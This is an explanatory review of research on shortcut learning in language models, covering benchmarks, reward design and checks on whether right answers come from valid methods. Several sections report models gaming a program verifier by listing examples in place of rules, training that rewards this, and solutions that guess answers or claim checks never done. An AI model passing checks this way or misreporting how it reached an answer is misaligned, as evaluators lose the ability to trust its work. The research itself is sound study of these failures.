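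The models were GPT-2 and OPT, which only continue text and have at most 13 billion parameters. On three sets of reviews and one of offensive posts, the trigger sentence lowered the accuracy of every size of OPT by 30 to 33 points on average. In two controls, the triggers mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points when they appeared only in the examples, and by less than 4 when they appeared only in the test items. The large drop therefore depends on the trigger appearing in both.

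Tang and colleagues also report that larger models relied on the triggers more, but their results support this only in part. The single-word trigger lowered scores by an average of 5 to 9 points for the three smaller OPT models and 19 for the largest, while the effect of the sentence trigger hardly varied with size. When the task was to extract names and dates, scores did not fall more for larger OPT models. It is also debatable whether following a planted trigger is a fault. The examples are meant to teach the task, and the trigger predicts their labels perfectly. A model that learns more from examples will learn this link too, although a person would probably ignore it.

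### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested eight chat models, including GPT-4, on Shortcut Suite, their collection of test sets for six suspected shortcuts in natural language inference (*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, 2024). Three of the sets come from the word-overlap test. For example, "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains the words "the senators contacted the artists", but doesn't imply that the senators contacted anyone. The other sets add negations or repetitive phrases at different positions, or rewrite the premise in the style of the Bible.

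The next table shows accuracy averaged over the three word-overlap sets. In each cell, the first figure is for examples where the overlap points to the right answer, and the second is for examples where it points to the wrong one.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70% / 37% | 98% / 16% | 69% / 43% | 96% / 85% |
| Direct answer, with solved examples | 59% / 56% | 92% / 24% | 100% / 3% | 94% / 88% |
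| Chain of thought | 66% / 41% | 55% / 58% | 72% / 47% | 96% / 85% |
| Chain of thought, with solved examples | 71% / 38% | 66% / 40% | 75% / 53% | 95% / 85% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more unless they write a chain of thought. The Llama 2 results clearly support this only when the prompt contains solved examples. In that case, accuracy on the conflicting items fell from 56% to 3% as model size increased. Without examples, the 13B model did worst and the 70B model did best. GPT-4 did far better than all of them, but it comes from another developer, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

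The 70B model's score of 3% looks like a shortcut rather than a general habit of answering "entailment", because it got 58% of ordinary three-way items right. With solved examples, ChatGLM3 6B scored exactly 100% and 0% on all three overlap sets, but only 36% on ordinary items, where a constant answer gets 33%. It probably gave nearly the same answer to everything, so these scores don't show whether it relied on word overlap.

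The gain from chain of thought was also uneven. Without solved examples, it raised average accuracy on the conflicting items by about 5 points across the eight models, nearly all of it from Llama 2 13B. But that model's accuracy on the agreeing items fell from 98% to 55%. Chain of thought stopped it from leaning towards "entailment" but left its overall accuracy at about 57%, not far above guessing. Llama 2 70B with solved examples did improve overall, from 51% to 64% on the conflicting and agreeing items combined. GPT-4's average barely changed, because large gains on one set offset losses on another.

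For the negation set, the researchers added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, and it answered "contradiction" more often, as it would if it were using the word "not" as a shortcut. But its accuracy also fell, to 67%, when the added phrases were repetitions such as "red is red", which contain no negation, so more than half of the loss may come from odd text in general. The repeated phrases are an imperfect control because they are longer and sometimes appear in the premise. One of the six negative phrases, "and history never change", is not a logical truth, so adding it could change the right answer.

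### Cues learned in further training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, can also teach a chat model to rely on a cue. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built training sets in which an irrelevant feature became more common as the label increased. They inserted "honestly" in none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. For another cue, they used Llama 2 70B to rewrite the reviews so that formal language was more common at higher ratings. They then tested each fine-tuned model on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

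The figures below are drops in macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label), on a scale from 0 to 1. The emotion data has four labels, from neutral to excited.

| Data and cue | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, the word "honestly" | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Yelp, formal or casual language | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Yelp, Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
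| Emotions, the word "honestly" | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Emotions, "honestly" or a synonym | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Emotions, Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Llama 2 13B lost more performance than the 7B model on both Yelp style cues, and far more on "honestly". On the emotion data, it lost less than the 7B model to "honestly" and its synonyms. Larger models therefore don't always resist cues better, but these results don't show that they generally resist them worse either. The 13B model also did worse than the 7B model on the Yelp style data before the cue was reversed, so its fine-tuning may have gone badly.

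These models were deliberately trained with a cue, but ordinary instruction tuning may contain such cues by accident, which would be more worrying. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) examines links between the form of a sentence and its subject. If most training questions of the form "Where is ... located?" are about geography, a model could learn to associate that form with geography and give a place name even when the words ask for something else.

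Training on artificial data with such links lowered the performance of OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on questions about named entities. Shaib also reports the effect in OLMo-2 7B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o on part of FlanV2, an existing collection of instruction data. The FlanV2 result matters more for judging chat models because it suggests that large models can pick up such a cue without a tester planting it. The effect could be weaker or stronger in the models OpenAI and Meta have released since.

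### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chat assistants in the first post all advised walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The misleading cue is the short distance, which is a good reason to walk on most errands but leads to the wrong answer when the errand requires the car.

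Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the answer "drive" doesn't show that a model took the car into account. The model may have learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. Such a model would still recommend driving if asked whether to walk to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

So they wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices, called CORE-100, in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In one, the edit changes a couch to a lamp. Both versions keep the tempting cue, which conflicts with the right answer in one and agrees with it in the other. Five people judged each version separately, and a pair entered the test only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version. The score is

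$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where p<sub>A</sub> is how often the model picks the more demanding action (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p<sub>R</sub> is how often it picks that action when the requirement is gone. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always picks the same action scores 0, even if that action is "drive".

The team put each question to ten models seven times, using versions available in July 2026.

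| Model | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it is removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 0.87 |

All ten models did worse when the tempting answer was right, the reverse of the pattern in BERT. On these questions, they more often imposed a requirement that didn't apply than followed the cue. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and never consistently missed a requirement that applied. An ordinary test, with only the items where the cue conflicts with the right answer, would have ranked it first and would not have revealed this fault. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings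 were used to decide which items to keep.

The original failure still occurs on questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. On these questions, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was correct only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models correctly recommended driving 46% of the time on average. Because these models are recent, the questions are easy, and the models tend to give the answer that the distance suggests, this is the best evidence here that a leading chat model can still follow an unsound shortcut.

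#### How the distance affects the answer

The researchers also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive". If a model understood that the car must be at the car wash, the distance should make no difference. But the preference for walking weakened with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash shifted the preference towards driving by 2 to 10 units of log-odds at every distance, but the preference still depended on distance. Six models began to prefer "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

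GPT-OSS-120B got the original question right at every distance because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its curve still had the same slope. On a wider set of questions in which something had to be at the destination, it was right only 32% of the time. In the distance experiment, every model had to choose without writing any reasoning first, so the results don't show how a model would decide after reasoning about the errand.

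#### Prompts that seem to help

Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score from 66% to 75% on an earlier, less carefully matched set of 500 questions. On the matched pairs, the same instruction didn't change accuracy when a requirement applied, but it made the model invent requirements more often, so S fell by 0.04. A general instruction to think step by step changed S by at most 0.013 for each of the four models tested. Only one of twelve planned comparisons showed a reliable gain, of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1.

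The grader can make the same mistake. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of the hidden requirement, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where the requirement had been removed. When given only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 sampled responses correctly. A tester should therefore give the grader separate instructions for each version, or make the answer format simple enough for a program to read.

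### Finding a cue that nobody has named

All these tests start from a cue that somebody already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for unknown cues. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might be accidental. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains "never".

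The researchers then use statistical tests to keep the patterns that go with a particular label, provided that the link also appears in a separate part of the data. This shows only that a cue is available, so they next check whether the classifier predicts the usual label too often on examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. Finally, they use a language model to edit the pattern out without changing the right answer, and measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

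This last step matters because models don't use every cue in their data. In MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. Editing confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model relied on the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. On two sets of film reviews, editing confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. Most of those patterns were words, such as praise or criticism, that are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion.

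In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the right label. But the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of any one pattern. The method also can't find cues that are hard to write as a short program, such as tone or topic.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested small classifiers whose training data they had. The training data of most leading chat models is secret, so outsiders can't run the first step the same way. They could instead search a large set of test questions for patterns that predict the model's wrong answers, then edit those patterns out of new questions. This could find a shortcut but wouldn't show where in training it came from.

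### Averaging over versions of the cue

Once a cue is known, a user can reduce its effect without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make one copy of the input for each possible value of the cue and average the model's predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s\, M(\tau(x, s))$$

Here τ(x, s) is the input x edited so that the cue has value s, M is the probability the model gives to one of two answers, and the weights w<sub>s</sub> add up to 1. The simplest choice is equal weights. The cue in the original input no longer affects the result, because the user averages over the same set of copies whatever that cue was.

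Suppose a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and gives a probability of 62% when the user offers no opinion. If the user calls the solution correct, the probability rises to 92%, and if the user calls it incorrect, it falls to 18%. The average of these two probabilities is 55%. For a weaker solution, which the model would rate at 38% without the user's opinion, the same shifts in log-odds give 82% and 8%, which average 45%. The better solution still has the higher average, but both averages are closer to 50% than the probabilities the model would give without the user's opinion. Averaging can therefore preserve the order of the answers while making the model's confidence less accurate.

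Matton and colleagues tried this on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The user's opinion about each solution was usually wrong. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Without fine-tuning, the models' mean AUROC was 0.11, so they mostly followed the user. Averaging with equal weights raised this to 0.61, and deleting the opinion gave 0.62. The models judged the solutions poorly even without the opinion, which may partly explain why it influenced them so much.

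The gain was much smaller, from an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, when the models had to tell lawyers' biographies from paralegals' and the cue was gender. The models had relied less on the cue in this task to begin with.

To average over a cue, the user has to know the cue and its possible values, and be able to change them without changing the right answer. This is easy when the cue is an opinion at the end of a prompt. It is much harder when the cue is word overlap, because changing the overlap often changes what the sentence means. Averaging would also be the wrong remedy for the car wash question. Distance is a good reason to walk or drive on most errands, so a model that ignored it would give worse advice about getting to the coffee shop.

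## Checking whether a right answer was reached by a valid method

A cue-conflict item exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut leads the model to a wrong answer, so the tester has to find questions on which the shortcut fails. If a shortcut gives the right answer to every question in a benchmark, a model that uses it scores the same as one that reasons correctly, just as sorting by position and sorting by shape both fitted the pictures of stars and moons.

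The tester therefore needs other evidence of how the model got its answers. The tester can remove information that every valid method needs and see whether the model still answers correctly, or change the form of the task so that only a valid method still works. Experts can also read the solutions, but this is the slowest check.

### Removing what the answer depends on

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models medical exam questions with and without the accompanying images, such as X-rays. The questions came from two collections named after the journals NEJM and JAMA.

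| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

A small drop here can be legitimate, because the written description of the patient may be enough for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 and o3 scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. For GPT-5 the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 45%, so luck can't explain the result. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. The other models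 were following instructions when they guessed, since the prompt told them to reply only with an option, but those guesses shouldn't be counted as skill at reading images.

The answer options seem to have helped GPT-5 answer without the images. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%, while its accuracy with images rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Either the model recognised the original set of options from its training data (a form of contamination), or the original wrong options hinted at the right one.

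Like the success of the premise-free classifier, this shows only that a shortcut was available, not that the model uses it when the image is there. In a more direct test, the researchers took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that recalled the old answers would have scored close to zero, so both models used the new image much of the time. The drop in accuracy could come from recall or, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, from harder images. Counting how many wrong answers repeat the old diagnosis would help to distinguish these causes.

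In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. In March and April 2025 they tested six models, all using a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The drops for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were 18, 23 and 25 answers, but the article's text and table disagree about which drop belongs to which model.

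The smallest drop, DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six correct answers, is uncertain. In an exact paired test, it is significant at the 5% level only if no answer went from wrong to right (p = 0.03 for six losses and no gains, and 0.07 for seven losses and one gain). The published confidence intervals also need checking, because every endpoint matches a whole number of questions out of 74, not 68.

The larger drops are real, but their cause is less clear. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on each. But to choose "None of the other answers", a model must reject every other option, while in the original it only had to find the best one. A model may also avoid that option because it is rarely correct in exams. A second set of questions, in which the same phrase replaces a wrong option, would help to measure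 this tendency and to identify a model that always chooses the phrase.

### Changing the form so that only a general rule works

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model gets descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program checks whether the model's output gives every train the right direction, so an output that only lists the examples, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", also passes.

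To tell the two apart, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and ran the program again on the same output. The rule about red cars still worked, but the list failed because train 0 no longer existed. The model answered only once, so random variation between runs couldn't have caused the difference.

| Model | Lists in place of rules, of 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a rule |
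|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Some outputs only reworded the list as a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

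A model can pass the second check without finding the intended rule. Renaming leaves colours and lengths unchanged, so a long rule that picks out each train by its features would also pass. Testing the model's output on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would catch such a shortcut.

### How rewarding the final answer can teach a shortcut

Helff and colleagues blame a form of reinforcement learning that uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward, with no separate reward for the method. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

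Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard puzzle. In six it looks for a rule, and it finds a correct one once. In the other two it lists the trains, and both lists pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.375. Each list scores 0.625 above the average, for a total of +1.25. The correct rule also scores 0.625 above the average, but the five failed searches each score 0.375 below it, so the total for looking for a rule is −1.25. Training will therefore make listing more common, even though a correct rule gets the same reward as a list.

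If every attempt at an easy puzzle passes, every score equals the average and training changes nothing. That would explain why most of the lists appeared on hard puzzles. If the program also checks each output on renamed trains, the lists fail and the average score drops to 0.125. The totals become +0.25 for looking for a rule and −0.25 for listing, so training now favours the valid method.

To test this, the researchers trained two copies of OLMo-3 7B that differed only in the check used for training. In the copy trained on the ordinary check, the reward for passing that check and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. The copy trained on the stricter check showed almost no gap.

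This is good evidence that a model can learn the shortcut from a weak check, at least a 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of puzzle. The comparison between finished models is weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so the researchers had to presume it, and because two OLMo-3 models that did have this kind of training produced no lists. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, produced a few.

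Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, derive a lower limit on the error of a model that has learned a shortcut:

$$R_{\mathrm{OOD}} \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

Here R is the average loss on unfamiliar problems, η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with valid reasoning, and δ is the smallest possible average loss on the rest. If the shortcut works on 80% of types and the loss on the others is at least 0.5, the average loss is at least 0.1. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so more examples of the same types can't lower the limit, but examples on which the shortcut fails can.

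The derivation assumes that, in training, the shortcut predicts the reward so well that valid reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. It then assumes that the trained model relies on the shortcut alone. The bound follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so it describes how much harm a shortcut would do but can't show that any particular chat model has learned one.

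The experiments are more informative. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B trained with feedback on either the final answer or each step. Each version attempted 472 problems from MATH, both in their original form and with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. On the originals, the two versions of each model scored within 2 points of each other. Under the changed rules, the versions trained on final answers lost 24 to 36 points, while those trained on steps lost 8 to 11. Unfamiliar rules are harder to follow, but this applies equally to both versions, so it doesn't explain the gap. If neither version practised on changed rules, the results are clear evidence that models with similar accuracy on ordinary problems can differ greatly in method.

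#### Tools called for the wrong reason

The reward can also miss an unsound step in an agent, a model that can call tools such as a web search. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. In one version, they put a meaningless web-index label on every factual question. They then put the label on GSM8K problems, which were not in the training set and don't need a search. The agent's search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would barely have revealed the problem.

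Attaching code-like labels to the mathematics problems did not make the agent run much unnecessary code on factual questions. The agent had hardly improved at mathematics during training, and the researchers think a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the agent uses that tool successfully. This is consistent with how rewards work, since a tool call that never leads to a right answer earns no reward. The label's meaning also mattered, as code-like labels on the factual questions raised unnecessary searching by at most 3.5 points.

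When Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call that another model judged unnecessary, the extra searches disappeared. But they measured this on mathematics problems, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. Each setting also had only one training run of 30 steps, with an artificial cue. With a different cue, an instruction about answer format, the extra searches did not appear when 70% or less of the training examples with the cue were factual questions. Accidental cues in ordinary training data may often be weaker than that.

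### Having experts read the solution

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for invalid shortcuts in solutions to hard science problems. They call a solution "hacked" if its answer is right but it replaces an essential step, one the problem is meant to test, with a strategy that experts would not accept for that step. Common examples are guessing a formula, searching numerically or recalling a likely answer and checking only that it fits. The same technique can be legitimate elsewhere. For example, trying candidates is fine if that is an accepted method and the solution covers every case.

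In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage matched, and stopped without calculating the percentage for thallium carbonate or nitrate. The answer was right, but the model's written reasoning did not rule out the other salts.

Another of their examples is much less convincing. A model was asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and searched nearby until the product matched. The researchers call this a hack because it avoids the intended number theory, but the method is sound because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. Their rates therefore include some solutions that are valid but unintended.

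Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each, and found shortcuts in 35.2%. The sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this figure doesn't estimate how common shortcuts are. The team then used the labels to calibrate a panel of three language models, which judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The panel flagged 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard collection, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 2.2% of those to easy problems. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition excludes them. The share of right answers that the panel flagged is more useful for judging a benchmark score.

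| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Leaving out the flagged answers moves GPT-5.5 from first to third among these models. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.7-Max.

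On the expert-labelled set, the panel caught only 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call all their rates lower bounds, but a panel with those error rates overestimates the share of shortcuts whenever the true share is below about 30%. A low rate such as Gemini's could consist largely of false alarms. The panel also used a different rule for solutions by its own members, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The model that wrote a solution did not judge it, and the other two had to agree. The finding that shortcuts are common on hard problems is therefore more reliable than the comparison between models.

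The team also tried to block the shortcuts with instructions, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,008 attempts at hard problems. The strictest prompt told the model to plan its derivation, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and say when it could not solve the problem rigorously. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of attempts. Right answers of the kind the panel flagged made up 4.8 of the 8.2 points lost, but the other 3.4 were right answers with an acceptable method, so the drop overstates how much of the original score came from shortcuts. A milder prompt, which stated the grading rule but allowed enumeration where appropriate, lowered accuracy only to 39.8% and barely changed the share of right answers with an acceptable method.

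### Sound shortcuts and misused ones

A test that penalises every departure from the long method would also penalise valid shortcuts. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,800 arithmetic questions in matched sets of three. A shortcut makes one question in each set easy, partly helps with another, and doesn't help with the control. For instance, rounding to 100 and then correcting helps with 98 × 34 but not with 47 × 40. The researchers tested five models, from GPT-4.1 mini to Llama 3.1 8B.

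When asked to work step by step, the models used a shortcut in 20 to 39% of their answers to four-digit questions where a good shortcut existed. A prompt encouraging "number sense" raised this to between 68 and 86%. For Qwen3 8B, that prompt hardly changed accuracy where the shortcut worked but lowered it by 8 to 10 points on the other questions. The model misused a sound method by applying it to questions where the reason for it did not hold.

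GPT-4.1 mini gained 8 or 9 points on all three types of question, including the controls, so the shortcuts can't be the only cause. The researchers cut answers off at 512 tokens, and answers with shorter working may have finished before the cutoff more often.

When asked whether a question had a quick solution, the models nearly always said yes, and GPT-4o mini said yes for every control. Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise when shortcuts apply, but some of their controls do have quick solutions. For example, most people can work out 47 × 40 in their heads by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. Another control, 33 × 87, is meant to have no answer options that can be ruled out, but the product must end in 1, which rules out two of the four. The models' loss of accuracy on controls is better evidence that they misuse shortcuts than these yes-or-no judgments are.

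### What written reasoning and internal evidence can prove

If a chain of thought contains a complete and correct derivation, a reader can verify the answer from the text alone. But the derivation doesn't prove that the model reached the answer that way, since it could have guessed first and written the derivation afterwards. Zhuang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and co-authors, which found that written reasoning can systematically misrepresent why a model gave its answer.

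Several of the studies above include similar cases. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain an answer it had given without the image, it invented a rationale. One solution that Ren and colleagues examined claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The single language model used before the panel accepted the claim, but an expert found that the number was 23² × 1,867. Chen and colleagues saw answer-trained models restate the new order of operations and then calculate in the usual order.

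A model's open admission that it is guessing is stronger evidence of an invalid method than a missing step, because a model can do some work without writing it down. One model in the science study wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing its answer. To test whether an answer depends on a written step, a tester can change that step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model either didn't rely on the step or noticed the change and corrected it.

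Interpretability research looks for the method inside the network. Nikankin and co-authors reported in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many small heuristics, each implemented by a few neurons, rather than with one general algorithm. Relying on heuristics doesn't make the method unsound. The last-digit rule for 33 × 87, for example, is a heuristic that is always true. To judge the method, researchers would have to test whether the heuristics together give the right answer for numbers outside the training data. The finding also doesn't show how a model multiplies when it writes out long multiplication, because the written steps can then supply the algorithm.

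Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B in a test that gave familiar symbols new meanings, such as "+" for multiplication. In the answer-trained versions, the probes could identify the symbol but did little better than chance at identifying its new meaning. In the step-trained versions, the probes could read the new meaning from the deeper layers. These results fit the difference in accuracy, but they come from a single run for each model. A simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and it can find information that the network never uses. To prove that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter it inside the network and show that the answer changes as predicted. Outsiders can do this with open models, but not with models they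 can reach only through a company's servers.

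## Comparing small and large models, and short and long reasoning

Larger models score higher on most tests. Finding out whether they also rely less on shortcuts requires comparing models that differ in size and as little else as possible, but most published comparisons change several things at once.

### Changing one thing at a time

| What to test | What to compare | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
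| Size | Several sizes from one family, such as Qwen3 4B, 8B and 32B | The sizes may have had different amounts of training data |
| Instruction tuning | The base and chat versions of one size | The chat version may expect questions in dialogue form |
| Reasoning | One model at every reasoning setting | Long answers may hit the length limit |

Today's ChatGPT differs from BERT in all three. Even the models in the February 2023 table differed in both size and instruction tuning, so the table can't show which of the two put ChatGPT ahead.

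Size can also mean either the number of parameters or the training compute, which is the amount of calculation used in pretraining. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) rank models by training compute because it predicts performance better than the number of parameters. They warn that this ranking can mislead when comparing models from different families, which differ in how much data they use per parameter.

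A larger model also usually starts from a higher accuracy on the original questions, which affects how far it can fall. One remedy is to fit a single equation to the results from all the sizes:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u_t + \alpha s + \beta v + \gamma s v$$

Here p is the chance of a right answer, u<sub>t</sub> is the easiness of question t, s is the logarithm of the model's size, and v is 0 for the original question and 1 for the changed one. If γ is positive, the change lowers the log-odds of a right answer less for larger models than for smaller ones.

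The averages that Romanou and colleagues published for spelling and spacing changes in Brittlebench give a rough version of this calculation.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop, in points | Error rate multiplied by | Drop, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 1.38 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
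| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

Misspellings caused the same loss in log-odds at all three sizes of Qwen3, so the larger models coped with them no better, although they were better at the questions. The larger models seem more robust when the loss is measured in points. The larger Llama lost less in log-odds than the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Another remedy is to ask both models the original questions several times, keep the questions that both always get right, and compare the models on changed versions of those. This is easier to explain than the equation, but it leaves out the hard questions, where size may matter most.

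### Whether the evidence really conflicts

Several results suggest that larger models are more robust. Du and colleagues' survey reports that larger versions of the same model lose less performance on unfamiliar data, and Qin and colleagues found larger models less sensitive to changes in the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the cues in their Yelp reviews, BERT lost 0.20 to 0.33 of its macro F1, while Llama 2 7B lost at most 0.06. But BERT and Llama also differ in design and training data.

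Greater size did not always help. Llama 2 13B was more easily misled than the 7B version on those same reviews, and *LANTERN* found no clear link between size and the damage from typing errors. In 2024, Howe and co-authors found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool in adversarial classification, in which someone alters a text to make a model put it in the wrong category. Size helped more when the researchers also trained the models on altered texts, since larger models needed fewer of these texts and often handled new kinds of attack better.

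Part of the conflict comes from how robustness is scored. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Larger versions wrote more correct code even when the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the gap between clean and buggy prompts also grew. If a small model succeeds on 10% of clean prompts and 5% of buggy ones, and a large model on 50% and 35%, the gap triples from 5 points to 15, but the loss in log-odds shrinks from 0.75 to 0.62.

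In Shortcut Suite, by Yuan and colleagues, larger Llama 2 models were less accurate than smaller ones on the conflicting items when the prompt contained solved examples. Researchers call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models get larger. The choice of score cannot explain this result, because accuracy fell on the changed items themselves.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

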